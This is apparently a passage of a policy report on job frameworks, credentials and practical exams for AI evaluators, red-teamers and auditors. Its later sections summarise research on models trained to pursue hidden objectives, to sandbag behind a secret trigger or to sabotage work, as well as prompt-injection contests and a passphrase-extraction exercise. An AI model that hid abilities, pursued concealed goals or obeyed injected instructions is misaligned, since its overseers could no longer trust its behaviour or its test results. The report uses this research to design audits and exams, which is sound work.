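Other parts of the government also rarely evaluated results. In 2025, 22 civilian agencies told GAO about 129 initiatives to recruit, train or keep cyber staff, and they had evaluated any aspect of only 13. Most of the initiatives were schemes such as scholarships and retention pay, so the finding doesn't show whether NICE works, but it does mean that nobody was collecting the information needed to find out.

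The best evidence that a shared vocabulary helps comes from GAO's 2023 interviews with six focus groups of NICE volunteers. Five groups praised the programme's products. Volunteers from industry said that the breakdown into roles had helped people from different organizations agree on what cybersecurity jobs should look like, and that a common language let people build tools and search for materials. These accounts are believable but weak evidence, because volunteers are likely to think well of a framework they give their time to, and GAO warned that the interviews do not support general conclusions. Some academic volunteers complained that no data existed on how well anyone had implemented the framework.

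The Department of Energy used the labels to compare how often people left eight critical work roles before a retention bonus and one year into it. Departures fell in four roles, stayed level in one and rose slightly in three. These mixed results, with no comparison group, are weak evidence that the bonus worked. Still, the department would have struggled to make the comparison without a consistent way of sorting its staff by the work they did.

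None of this evidence compares workers hired or trained using NICE with similar workers hired or trained without it, or links accurate labels to fewer break-ins. GAO's findings show that agencies used the framework and often applied it badly, but not whether applying it perfectly would make an agency safer.

An AI framework could avoid part of this problem by labelling assignments instead of employees. Each audit report would list who did each task and which tasks nobody did. Illinois already requires the lead auditor to sign. Nobody would have to decide what share of someone's week makes them an auditor. After a few years, a regulator could compare audit findings with the backgrounds of the people who did the audits. NICE never gathered this kind of information.

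### The Defense Department's AI roles

The Defense Department keeps its own catalogue, the DoD Cyber Workforce Framework, which resembles NICE but also covers military work. When NIST dropped two categories of roles from NICE, it pointed users to the department's version. The department uses these roles to decide who needs which qualification under its 8140 policy. It also went further than NIST on AI by creating entire AI roles with their own tasks.

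Its AI Test and Evaluation Specialist tests whether AI systems are robust, secure and trustworthy, and whether they stay that way. This is the nearest match to an AI evaluator. The AI Risk and Ethics Specialist teaches AI developers about the risks of AI and assesses a system's technical and social risks, from design or purchase through to use. That overlaps with an auditor's work but includes advising the people whose system is being assessed, which an independent auditor should avoid. The Red Team Specialist imitates an adversary to expose weaknesses in the department's systems and defences. This is a cybersecurity role, so attacking a chatbot's safeguards is at best a marginal part of it.

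All three roles suit an organization that examines systems it owns or intends to buy. The department normally has a reason to want to know if its testers find a serious fault. An auditor of an advanced model, by contrast, works for the benefit of outsiders and examines a system whose owner has a large financial stake in its release. None of the department's roles, as broadly defined, makes a person responsible for deciding whether a developer's public claims are true, recording what the developer refused to show, or signing an opinion that the public can rely on.

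Testing advanced models also involves some technical work that general test roles don't make explicit. A tester has to find out what a model can do when someone pushes it to its limits, and consider whether it behaves differently when it can tell it is being tested. An organization could fairly easily add statements on both to the department's test role. Adding statements would not fix the role's lack of independence, which depends on who employs the tester and who can stop publication.

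### Drafts for the three AI jobs

The drafts below follow NIST's rules and use the hypothetical developer from earlier and its claims about network break-ins, safeguards and the release decision. They also add a product that an assessor can inspect, which NICE statements lack.

**AI evaluator**

| Task | Knowledge of | Skill in | Observable product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define the capability to measure. | how attackers break into company networks | turning a broad claim into a measurable question | A test plan, dated before the first run, that states which result would contradict the claim |
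| Select the test networks. | sampling | judging how closely a practice network resembles a real one | A list of the 40 networks with the reason for each, and the kinds of target that are missing |
| Search for leaked solutions. | how test answers get into training data | tracing public copies of a test | A log of the searches and of any networks dropped as a result |
| Configure the model's tools. | software that lets a model operate a computer | getting the best performance from a model | A record of every setup and its score |
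| Estimate the success rate. | statistical uncertainty | calculating a margin of error | A result that a colleague can recompute from the raw records |

**AI red-teamer**

| Task | Knowledge of | Skill in | Observable product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree the limits of the exercise. | laws on computer misuse and illegal content | drafting precise permissions | A signed document that lists permitted targets, forbidden material and an emergency contact |
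| Map the routes into the system. | how models take in outside text | tracing the movement of data | A diagram that marks each place where an attacker could insert an instruction |
| Attack the safeguards. | published methods of attack | adapting an attack that has failed | A log of all attempts, including the failures |
| Reproduce each successful attack. | random variation in a model's answers | isolating the steps that matter | Instructions for a stranger, with the number of successes and attempts |
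| Rate the harm from each answer. | the subject of the answer, such as network intrusion | telling usable help from help that only sounds dangerous | A rating with reasons, which a second specialist can check |

**AI auditor**

| Task | Knowledge of | Skill in | Observable product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the criteria for each claim. | the developer's safety framework | turning a promise into something that evidence could disprove | A list of criteria, dated before the evidence arrives |
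| Trace test results to their source. | how developers number and store model versions | matching records from different systems | A file that links each result to the exact model version behind it |
| Repeat a sample of the developer's tests. | test design | running someone else's test from its documentation | The old and new results side by side, with an explanation of any gap |
| Interview the people who approved the release. | how companies make and record decisions | asking questions that don't suggest the answer | Notes that mark each conflict between an interview and a document |
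| Record the limits of the evidence. | what each claim would need as proof | recognizing when missing material prevents a conclusion | A list of refused requests and their effect on the opinion |
| Issue an opinion on each claim. | degrees of assurance | weighing evidence that conflicts | A signed finding that the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't settle it |

Some requirements in these drafts guard against the typical mistakes of each job. Evaluators tend to underestimate what a model can do, so the evaluator must record every setup she tries, which lets a reader see whether she stopped after the first. Red-teamers log their failed attempts so that a reader can judge how hard they tried. The auditor sets criteria before seeing the evidence, because someone who has already seen it can easily settle on a standard that it happens to meet.

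The auditor's third task requires much the same knowledge and skill as the evaluator's job. In NICE's format, both roles would use the same statements, and an audit team could bring in an evaluator for that part. The lead auditor would still need to know enough to notice a bad test.

A product can also mislead, since people can fill in a log after the event and a well-presented file may hide poor judgment. An assessor who only checks that the file exists has gone back to checkbox compliance, so each product needs a quality standard too. Of the knowledge in the tables, "published methods of attack" most clearly belongs in a frequently revised annex.

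### Making two assessors agree

NIST's rules make statements clear but not easy to score. In version 2.2.0, NIST narrowed "Skill in creating policies" to cover only policies that reflect legal, regulatory and organizational requirements. The new wording is better, but two people could still read the same policy and disagree about whether it reflects those requirements well enough.

An AI framework might contain the statement "Skill in red-teaming AI models." It follows the format, because it starts with "Skill in" and a verb and refers to something an observer could watch. But one assessor might reward the candidate with the most successful attacks, and another the candidate with the most original one. A narrower statement would be:

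> Skill in reproducing an attack on a model's safeguards.

The conditions and the pass mark can go into a separate assessment note, so that the statement stays short and employers can reuse it. The note might read as follows:

- *Setup.* Examiners take a fixed version of a model and instruct it never to reveal a passphrase. They give the candidate the record of a conversation in which it revealed one anyway. From their own trials, they know that the attack works about half the time.
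- *Work.* The candidate has two hours with the model to write instructions for repeating the attack.
- *Score.* The examiners change the passphrase. A tester who has not seen the record follows the instructions in 20 new conversations. The candidate passes if the new passphrase appears in at least five.

Two assessors will now agree almost every time, because either can search the 20 conversations for the passphrase. Changing the passphrase prevents the candidate from passing by writing the old one into the instructions.

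The pass mark of five also keeps luck under control. If the instructions are good and the attack works half the time, the chance of four or fewer successes in 20 is

(1 + 20 + 190 + 1,140 + 4,845) / 2^20 ≈ 0.006

The numbers in the bracket count the ways to get zero, one, two, three or four successes, and 2^20 is the number of possible sequences. A good candidate would therefore fail by bad luck about six times in a thousand. If the instructions were so poor that the attack worked only one time in 20, the candidate would pass by good luck about three times in a thousand.

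The exercise is precise, but it measures only one small part of red-teaming, and someone who never had an original idea could pass it. Because it uses a harmless passphrase, it also does not test whether the candidate can recognize a dangerous answer. That skill would need a separate statement, with two specialists rating the same answers independently and a published figure for how often they agree. If they seldom agree, the framework should not claim to test that skill yet.

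### AI red-teaming and cybersecurity

The drafts treat AI red-teaming as a separate job. Making it a branch of cyber red-teaming might be simpler, since cyber red-teaming already has employers and training and is listed in the Defense Department's catalogue.

A security tester who moves into AI brings habits that a newcomer would need years to form. Security and AI red-teamers both work with permission and within agreed limits, think like an opponent, and write up their attacks so that the owner can repeat them. An AI product also includes plenty of ordinary software, and an attacker may go after stored passwords or the tools that let the model send email and run programs. Hiding an instruction in a document that a model will read resembles older attacks that trick a program into treating data as commands. NIST's reuse of 52 existing statements for AI Security suggests that much of the knowledge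 carries over too.

Cybersecurity frameworks fit AI red-teaming worst in how testers recognize success. A penetration tester can usually tell whether she got in, but an AI red-teamer may not know whether the answer she got from a model matters. It takes a chemist to tell whether a set of instructions would work, and a doctor to notice a dangerous dose in otherwise sensible advice. An insult may be obvious only to someone who speaks the dialect. In such cases no one has broken into anything, and the model may have done only what its software allows.

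Research on AI red-teamers partly supports this concern. Zhang and colleagues compare red-teaming with content moderation, which suggests that the work is largely judging what people should not see. If software increasingly supplies the attacks, as it did in Park and colleagues' experiment, judging the results becomes a larger share of the human job, and cybersecurity training covers that part least.

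How much a red team needs expertise outside security depends on the product. For an AI agent that writes code inside a company's network, the worst failures probably look like security failures, and a cyber red team with some extra training could find most of them. For a chatbot that teenagers use for company, a psychologist might find problems much faster than a penetration tester would. A developer could test this by giving the same system to a security team and a mixed team of equal size, then having outside specialists rate the findings without knowing which team each came from.

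It is probably better to define a separate AI red-teamer role that reuses cybersecurity statements wherever they fit, with competency areas for subjects such as chemistry, medicine and child safety. Nobody could master all of these, so the team as a whole should be required to cover them. NICE allows for this, since Petersen and colleagues describe building teams from roles or from competencies. A toxicologist on such a team would need to understand the limits of the exercise and how to handle dangerous answers, but would not need a certificate in network security, and requiring one would exclude them.

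## Choosing a credential: what certificates predict

A framework that describes a job also needs an assessment to show who can do it. The assessment is worth paying for only if it has *predictive validity*, meaning that people who do well on it also tend to do well at work. Cybersecurity employers have relied on certificates for decades with very little evidence that they predict job performance. The most useful study, from July 2026, supports one hands-on certificate as a predictor of performance in work that closely resembles its exam, but it doesn't test the better-known written certificates.

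### Three ways to prove competence

Candidates can sit a written exam, take a practical test, or work under a supervisor who eventually signs them off.

Written exams are the cheapest way to test candidates. For example, the certifier GIAC tests open-source intelligence (finding information in public sources) with a supervised two-hour exam that has 75 questions and a pass mark of 69 percent. In a discussion paper for the NICE community, Morris, Spires and colleagues (2024) point out that multiple-choice exams let a certifier measure many candidates against the same baseline at very low cost. But reusing questions makes cheating easier, because people can memorize leaked answers. One interviewee in *Cybersecurity Certifications Matter* (James and Callen, 2018) recalled the "paper certs" of the late 1990s, which people earned by memorizing material and which had little to do with whether they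 could do the job.

Practical tests take more effort, because somebody has to build a realistic system, decide what good work on it looks like and check that two markers would give the same score. Morris and colleagues work through a single task from a NICE role that has nearly 30, and conclude that creating and running such tests takes a great deal of time and labour. Candidates gain less from memorizing answers, but they can have a friend or an AI tool do the work, especially if they have 24 hours at home. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) points out that good results with AI help don't necessarily show what a person can do alone. Banning AI isn't an easy answer, since red-teamers now use it at work. Xi, Shao and colleagues (2026) write that educators still lack validated, fair designs for hacking contests in which people may work with AI.

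Supervised sign-off is the second half of the Defense Department's 8140 requirement. The supervisor sees real work over weeks or months, so it is hard for someone else to do the work in the candidate's place. But the supervisor may have low standards, or may pass a weak colleague because the team is short of staff. Sign-off also requires an experienced person to spend time watching an inexperienced one, and AI auditing has very few experienced auditors to sign off the first generation. None of the studies discussed below compares supervisors' judgments with later performance, so it is unknown how well sign-off predicts performance in security work.

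### The GAMBiT study

The Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) project studied whether decoys could slow attackers down by exploiting their mental biases. The researchers needed participants with the skill to attack a network, so they had to find out which kind of screening identified them.

Beltz, Doty and colleagues (2025) describe the exercise in *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments*. Each participant received a separate copy of a simulated company network with about 40 virtual machines and had two eight-hour days to break in, explore and copy valuable files. The researchers ranked progress from 1, the entry point, to 12, the most deeply protected machines.

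Beltz, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)* that 269 people completed a screening questionnaire across the three rounds, and 203 passed it. Of these, 148 took a hands-on skills test, a capture-the-flag contest in which candidates prove that they have broken into a system by retrieving text hidden inside it. The test was passed by 100 people, and 61 finished the exercise.

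*Efficiency and Equity in Screening for Participants in Representative Cybersecurity Studies* (2026) compares this test with the OSCP, a hacking certificate from the training company OffSec. To earn the OSCP, candidates spend about a day breaking into practice machines and then write a report on how they did it. OSCP holders scored higher than non-holders on the skills test (p < 0.001) and got further in the exercise (p = 0.002). If holders and non-holders were equally good, a gap in progress at least that large would occur by chance about twice in a thousand tries, but the p-value doesn't measure the gap's size.

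The skills test also predicted progress, with a rank correlation of 0.344, where 0 means no relation between the order of the test scores and the order of progress, and 1 means that the two orders are identical. A model that used both the test and the certificate explained 5.2 percentage points more of the variation in progress than one that used the certificate alone. The researchers recommend a mixed approach, with the certificate as an efficient proxy and the skills test to find capable people who don't have one. That would partly address the National Research Council committee's concern about losing self-taught hackers.

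Two other analyses had similar results. Beltz and colleagues had already found that participants with higher skills-test scores got further than the rest (p = 0.0424). *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiment 2*, a data sheet from IARPA, the intelligence research agency that funded the work, also reports that higher-skilled participants made more progress. But these results come from the same participants, so they don't independently confirm the finding.

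In both the OSCP exam and the GAMBiT exercise, a person works alone with Kali Linux, a hacking toolkit that OffSec maintains, and tries to get into unfamiliar machines. Success at one should therefore predict success at the other. The exercise did not measure other skills a working penetration tester needs, such as agreeing on limits with a client, judging which weaknesses matter and persuading somebody to fix them.

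The study also doesn't show that earning the OSCP makes people more capable, since abler people may be more likely to take it. An employer can use the certificate to identify the stronger of two applicants either way. But the distinction matters a great deal to a government considering paying for 500 people to take the course, because the training may not improve their skills.

### How screening changes the figures

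All 61 participants had already passed the skills test, so the people most likely to struggle were missing from the sample. This restriction of range, as statisticians call it, probably makes the test look like a weaker predictor than it is.

A rough correction is possible. If scores follow a bell curve, a rank correlation of 0.344 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.36. About a third of the 148 people who took the skills test failed it. Cutting off the lowest third of a bell curve shrinks the spread of scores to about 69 percent of what it was, so the full group's spread was about 1.45 times that of the people who passed. The standard formula then gives an estimate for everyone who took the test:

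(0.36 × 1.45) / √(1 − 0.36² + 0.36² × 1.45²) ≈ 0.49

This assumes that the 61 who finished were typical of the 100 who passed, but people who dropped out of the two-day exercise may have differed in skill or patience. Two features of the exercise probably weakened the correlation further. Most participants never got past rank 2 of 12, so the ranking barely separated them. And 41 of the 61 encountered decoys, which added variation that had little to do with the skills the test measured.

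Sampling error matters more than any of this. With 61 people, a 95 percent confidence interval for the rank correlation runs from about 0.1 to 0.55, so the skills test might be nearly useless or rather good. A second study of the same size could easily produce a quite different correlation.

Screening probably also narrowed the gap between OSCP holders and non-holders. The non-holders in the exercise had all passed the hands-on test, so they were presumably better than most people without an OSCP. The extra 5.2 points from the skills test would probably be larger among unscreened applicants too, because the test had already removed the people it was best at identifying.

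The right correlation to use depends on the applicants. A security firm whose candidates have all passed a similar test should use the uncorrected correlation. The corrected one fits better for a new AI auditing body that accepts applications from anyone.

### When a modest correlation is worth paying for

A correlation is hard to judge by itself, so it helps to turn it into a number of people. Take everyone in the top half on the test. If scores and job performance both follow bell curves, the share of them who are also in the top half on the job is

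1/2 + arcsin(0.36)/π ≈ 0.62

An employer who hires 100 people from the top half of test scorers gets about 62 above-average workers, compared with 50 from picking at random. The other 38 are below average despite their scores. With the corrected correlation of 0.49, the number of above-average workers rises to about 66.

Suppose the test costs $1,000 per candidate and the employer tests two people for each one hired. Testing for 100 hires then costs $200,000 and brings in 12 more above-average workers, at about $17,000 each. The test is worth buying if an above-average worker brings in at least $17,000 more than a below-average one before leaving. That seems very likely for the lead auditor of an advanced AI model, since one missed fault could cost far more, but it probably isn't true for an assistant who matches version numbers under close supervision.

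The skills test adds less if the employer already knows who holds a good certificate. It then explains an extra 5.2 percentage points of variation, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.23 (the square root of 0.052). On the same assumptions, the share of above-average workers rises from 50 to only about 57 percent, and each additional above-average worker costs roughly $27,000. This is a good reason to save the skills test for people without the certificate, as the GAMBiT researchers suggest.

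The same errors do more harm when a test is compulsory. Of every 100 people who score in the bottom half, about 38 would have been above average on the job. If one employer turns them away, they can work somewhere else, but a regulator that requires the test shuts them out of AI auditing altogether, and the field is already short of people.

### Experience as an alternative

Employers who distrust certificates often ask for years of experience, as Reeder advised in 2014. The evidence for experience is mixed.

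In an experiment published in 2013, researchers hired 30 developers to review the code of a small web application for security flaws. The application had seven known flaws of three common types. No developer found all seven, and more experienced developers were not reliably more accurate or effective. Developers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones. Some of them may have been readier to report anything suspicious, and a test that counts only correct findings would reward them for doing so.

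Of the studies here, this one comes closest to an auditor's task, because the developers examined something other people had built. But they weren't security specialists, and one small application is a narrow sample of work.

Experience was a better predictor of performance in contests where student teams defend a network. *Team Performance in a Series of Regional and National US Cybersecurity Defense Competitions* covers the national finals and four regional rounds of one such competition. The researchers scored teams on keeping services running, helping users, completing business tasks that arrived during the contest, and holding off a team of professional-style attackers. More experienced teams did better on all of these except helping users. Teams that had trained on simulators did better too, although they may also have had better coaches and more money.

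*Cyber Teaming and Role Specialization in a Cyber Security Defense Competition* (2018) reports less consistent results from a 2017 regional round with eight teams of eight students. Taken alone, years of experience predicted how well a team kept its services running and completed business tasks, but not how well it reported incidents or held off the attackers. The larger study had found that experience did predict how well teams held off attackers, and eight teams are too few to settle the disagreement. Average experience per team ranged only from about one and a half to three and a half years, so the study couldn't show much about veterans.

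Self-reported experience can also mislead. *Measuring Human Performance within Computer Security Incident Response Teams* (McClain, Silva and colleagues, 2015), a Sandia National Laboratories study, examined 26 people in two training exercises on investigating cyberattacks. On average, the participants reported only one to three months of experience with most of the topics, yet their teams completed many of the challenges. A two-year experience requirement would have excluded most of the participants.

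Differences in feedback may explain the mixed results. A team that misconfigures a mail server finds out within minutes, because users complain and the score drops. Someone who overlooks a flaw in code may never hear about it and may repeat the mistake for years. If so, experience should help AI red-teamers more than AI auditors, because red-teamers can see at once whether an attack worked, while auditors seldom learn what they missed. Nobody seems to have tested this, but it is a reason not to accept ten years of auditing as proof that someone audits well.

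### Written certificates and the surveys that praise them

No published study seems to have tested whether people with written-exam certificates such as CISSP or Security+ do measurably better security work than people without them. The nearest evidence is NIST's small test of forensic examiners, which grouped many different certificates together and included too few uncertified people for a meaningful comparison. In a paper whose title states that certifications matter, James and Callen acknowledge that there is "no consensus as to whether certification improves workplace performance". Their own evidence comes from interviews with 12 people from one researcher's professional network.

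Certifiers do study their exams, but usually not to find out whether scores predict job performance. GIAC, for example, cites a psychometric standard-setting study. In such a study, experts typically estimate how a barely competent candidate would do on each question, and the certifier derives the pass mark from their estimates. This makes the pass mark less arbitrary, but it doesn't show that people who score 70 percent do better work than people who score 60.

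Without performance data, defenders of certificates cite the job market, which shows what employers want but not whether certificates predict performance. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) treats employers' preferences and higher pay as proof that certificates are reliable signs of competence, and gives a salary range of $63,000 to $152,000 for OSCP holders. A NIST leaflet makes a similar case, citing a pay gap of nearly $8,400 between certified and uncertified IT staff. But employers may pay for a certificate because a customer or government contract requires one, and certified staff may earn more because they are older or work for richer companies.

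Surveys have the same weakness. The NIST leaflet also reports that 94 percent of respondents thought their certified colleagues added more value than the certification cost. ISC2, which issues the CISSP, surveyed 1,533 professionals for *The Value of Cybersecurity Certifications* (2026), all of whom already held at least one certificate. About two-thirds called certificates very impactful for their careers, but they had paid for certificates and were answering an organization that sells them.

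The evidence against certificates is no better. Forrester's *Acknowledging Our Love-Hate Relationship With Security Certifications* reports that 53 percent of the social media posts and comments analyzed, written by 200 security workers in 2021 and 2022, were negative. Forrester concludes that certificates "don't make you a better practitioner; they make you a better candidate". That may well be true, but Forrester didn't measure anyone's work either, and people with a grievance are more likely to post.

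Written exams may still be useful despite the lack of evidence, but how useful depends on the task. An examiner could describe an AI model that broke into none of 40 practice networks and ask whether its true success rate could still be 5 percent. A candidate who wrongly says no would probably make the same mistake in a real report, so the question is a reasonable test of whether they can interpret such results. It would be much harder to test on paper whether a red-teamer can adapt an attack that has just failed. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* reports that AI models have accumulated a great deal of security knowledge that does not directly translate into solving hacking tasks. People may differ from models in this respect, but the finding is a reason for caution about certificates that test only knowledge.

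A cheap written exam could sensibly come first, to turn away people who lack the basics, followed by a practical test for those who pass. The written exam should have a low pass mark, because nobody knows whether top scorers are any better at the job than people who score in the middle.

### AI credentials on sale

Several organizations already sell AI certificates. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, offers one called Advanced in AI Audit. IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, certifies AI Governance Professionals. CompTIA has added SecAI+ to the range that includes Security+, and OffSec has an AI Red Teamer certificate in the style of the OSCP. The last column of the table compares each with the tasks in the draft job descriptions above.

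| Certificate | What it examines | Format | Important tasks it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced in AI Audit (ISACA) | AI governance and risk, AI operations, audit tools and techniques | Multiple choice, for people who already hold an audit qualification | Tracing a result to a model version, interviewing staff, writing an opinion |
| AI Governance Professional (IAPP) | AI laws and standards, and how a company should manage the AI it builds or uses | Multiple choice | Almost all the tasks of the three jobs, since it is for people who manage AI inside a company |
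| SecAI+ (CompTIA) | Protecting AI systems, using AI in security work, governance | Multiple choice and short simulated tasks | Designing a capability test, judging whether an answer is dangerous |
| AI Red Teamer (OffSec) | Attacking AI systems and the software around them | Practical | Judging harm in subjects outside security, such as medicine |

All four certificates date from 2024 or later, so researchers have had little time to track their holders at work. No study seems to have compared holders with non-holders on measured performance in AI testing or auditing.

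OffSec's certificate has the most promising format for red-teamers. The OSCP's results in the GAMBiT study concern a different exam and a different kind of work, so they can't be credited to this certificate. They make it plausible that a hands-on exam in attacking AI systems would predict success at attacking them, but give no reason to think it would predict whether someone can recognize a dangerous answer about drug doses.

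ISACA's certificate is the closest match for auditors, and its most informative feature may be its entry requirement, an existing audit qualification. Someone who holds one has probably learned to weigh evidence and keep records, which are among the longer-lasting skills of the job. The exam also tests knowledge of AI, some of which will soon be out of date. A company that has to hire an auditor this year could reasonably use the certificate to make a shortlist, then ask each candidate to review a sample file and write an opinion on it.

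IAPP's certificate shows that its holders have knowledge someone on an audit team needs, but it doesn't qualify them to test or audit advanced models. A regulator that accepted it as a qualification for that work would be very close to credentialism. SecAI+ suits security staff who protect their employer's AI systems, which is roughly what NICE's AI Security area covers.

Any of these certifiers could test whether its exam predicts practical skill. It would give the exam to a few hundred people and then set all of them the same realistic task, such as finding planted flaws in a system. Markers who didn't know the exam results would score the work. People who failed the exam would have to do the task too, because excluding them would restrict the range of scores, the same problem that makes the GAMBiT figures hard to interpret. The certifier would also have to commit in advance to publishing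 the result, because a company that sells an exam has little reason to publicize a near-zero correlation between exam and task scores.

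## Building a practical test for AI evaluators and red-teamers

A practical test of AI evaluators and red-teamers needs an answer key. An examiner can create one by training flaws into some models, leaving others clean, and giving both to candidates without saying which is which. Every candidate gets the same time and access. The examiner then counts the flaws they found and the clean models they wrongly reported as flawed, and grades their written reports. Researchers at AI companies and a government institute have already run tests like this, mostly to compare auditing methods, and their results suggest how to design one for people.

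### The hidden-objectives experiment

Most of these tests build on *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which Marks, Treutlein and colleagues published in March 2025. They first taught a language model about errors in reward models, the automated graders that score a model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit some of those errors, favouring whatever it expected the graders to score highly, and to keep this aim secret. Four teams investigated the model without knowing how the researchers had trained it.

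*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Those three could inspect the model's internals and search its training data. They used tools that turn internal activity into readable concepts, searches for suspicious training documents, and prompts that led the model to reveal the objective. The fourth team could only query the model, and it failed.

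The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how good the teams were. The losing team may have been as able as the others, and one model is too few to tell. An exam has to give every candidate the same access, even though auditors' access varies widely in real engagements.

The experiment also had no clean model, so teams weren't penalized for being too suspicious. Each person could take part only once, because an auditor who already knows the answer can't be tested on finding it. Anthropic (2025) avoided this problem in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* by using AI agents, which can start each audit with no memory of the last.

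### Clean models and false alarms

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) added clean models. Sandbagging, or hiding an ability during a test, is a particular problem for AI evaluators because it makes a dangerous model look harmless. A red team trained two models to underperform unless the prompt contained a secret trigger. It also prepared three clean models and gave two of them odd habits, such as switching languages while reasoning, to provoke false alarms. A blue team of three or four people then had 160 person-hours to work out which models were sandbagging.

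The blue team classified only one of the five models correctly. It accused all three honest models of sandbagging and was confident that only Cedar, a sandbagger, was fit for release. With another 80 hours and permission to retrain the models, it classified two correctly, which is below the average of 2.5 expected from random guessing.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had the opposite result in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic, without teaching them to hide it, and mixed in two versions without this training. An AI agent held about 2,100 test conversations, and one researcher used the results to classify all five models correctly within two hours. Random guessing would classify all five correctly 1 time in 32.

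The gap between the two results probably has more to do with the models than with the people. To interpret a mark, an examiner has to know how hard each model is, which requires trying the models on experienced people first. An exam built from models like Cedar might fail almost everyone, including people worth hiring.

Taylor and colleagues' rule for winning is a good starting point for scoring. The blue team had to put a probability of at least 90 percent on each sandbagger and at most 50 percent on each honest model, and support every accusation with evidence that a referee rated at least 4 out of 7 for legibility. A team can't win by accusing every model, but someone who is 85 percent sure gains by exaggerating to 90. Penalizing candidates by the squared distance between their probability and the truth (1 for a sandbagger, 0 for an honest model) removes this incentive, because they do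 best on average by giving their real estimate. The blue team put 95 percent on one honest model, which would add 0.95² ≈ 0.90 penalty points, while an answer of 50 percent would add 0.25.

The secret trigger also gives examiners a numerical answer key for testing evaluators. An examiner can use the trigger to measure what the model can really do, then compare the result with the candidate's estimate. The comparison directly tests whether the candidate has underestimated the model, which is the typical mistake evaluators make.

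### How automated auditors score

Because AI agents can repeat a test, researchers have much more data on them than on people. In 13 percent of single runs, Anthropic's investigator agent found the objective that Marks and colleagues had planted. It often failed because it fixated on an early guess. Pooling the findings of many runs raised the success rate to 42 percent. Another agent discovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person had to read the many conversations it had flagged.

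AuditBench contains 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests. Sheshadri and colleagues tested an agent that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It identified the behaviour in 35.5 percent of runs with ordinary chat and in 58.0 percent with the best additional tool. Agents built on the strongest models of late 2026 would presumably do better. Across all tools, the average success rate was 51.3 percent on the easiest group of models and 22.2 percent on the hardest. Both groups had the same 14 behaviours and differed only in how they were trained, so the training method greatly affects how hard a planted flaw is to find.

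The agent could submit ten guesses, and one correct guess was enough. That is reasonable for comparing tools but too lenient for testing people, because a client who receives ten guesses has to investigate all of them. But in *Distill to Detect* (2026), a report has to name the specific behaviour, such as a preference for owls, and "the model seems biased" counts as a failure. An exam for people could keep that standard and allow one guess per model.

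### What contests show about skill

Public red-teaming contests have tested far more people than these auditing games have. In September 2025, the security companies HackerOne and Hack The Box ran a ten-day contest with 11 tasks. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports that 504 participants registered, 217 solved at least one task and 72 solved all 11. Some of the 287 who solved no tasks may not have attempted any.

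The first task told us almost nothing about differences in skill, because 213 of the 217 active players solved it. The last task was much more informative, since 73 of the 124 players who solved at least ten tasks solved it, compared with one of the other 93. Even so, a third of the active players got full marks, so the contest couldn't rank its best performers. An exam that only has to separate competent candidates from incompetent ones can concentrate on tasks of medium difficulty, but one that grades candidates also needs a few tasks that hardly anyone finishes.

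Results were also uneven in larger contests. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to manipulate AI agents, of which 8,648 succeeded. A few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. The researchers identified five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked on several models, and in four of the groups a single person had supplied every attack. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier contest in which almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which over 62,000 succeeded. In both contests, only about 3 percent of attempts worked.

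These results suggest that an exam should count distinct weaknesses. The largest of the five groups contained 63 attacks, so under a simple count of successes, one person would have received credit 63 times for essentially one discovery. Candidates also need to attack the same models. In Dziemian and colleagues' contest, the success rate was 0.5 percent against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 17-fold difference unrelated to any one candidate's ability. Because successful attacks did not always work again on the same model, markers should repeat each attack several times before accepting or rejecting it.

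If a few red-teamers find most of the weaknesses, a pass-or-fail result leaves out much of what a client wants to know. Publishing grades or scores would help clients tell exceptional red-teamers from adequate ones.

### How instructions change the results

What red-teamers find also depends on what the examiner asks them to look for. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods. The instructions ranged from a single line to several hundred words. Some named one risk, while others just told people to make the AI behave badly.

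The researchers then rewrote the instructions from five real exercises into 45 versions. They had an AI attacker follow each version against five models, for a total of 22,500 attacks. The success rate was 21.7 percent when the instructions included examples and 14.4 percent when they didn't. Attacks succeeded less often when the instructions defined harm (15.1 percent) than when they didn't (18.7 percent). Medium-length instructions did worse than both short and long ones.

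People may respond differently from AI attackers. The effects of examples and definitions are also less certain than they look, because each of the five originals either had them throughout or lacked them throughout, and the originals differed in other ways. But even a much smaller effect would matter in an exam. Suppose two equally able candidates each make 100 attempts and need 18 successes to pass. If one has a success rate of 21.7 percent and the other 14.4 percent, the first passes roughly 85 percent of the time and the second roughly 20 percent.

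Giving all candidates the same instructions makes the exam fair between them, but the wording still determines which skills it measures. Feffer and colleagues estimate that a typical change in the risk named in the instructions shifted the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, almost as much as a typical change of target model (1.31). An exam that mentions only network attacks will therefore mostly identify people who are good at finding those. The examiner should publish the general instructions with the pass rates, so that employers know what a pass means. The exam should also include at least one task with a vague brief, because clients often don't know what to ask for.

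### Setting the pass mark

Suppose the exam has 10 flawed models and candidates pass if they find at least 7 of the flaws. Someone who finds half of all such flaws in the long run can still pass by luck, with a probability of

(120 + 45 + 10 + 1) / 1,024 ≈ 0.17

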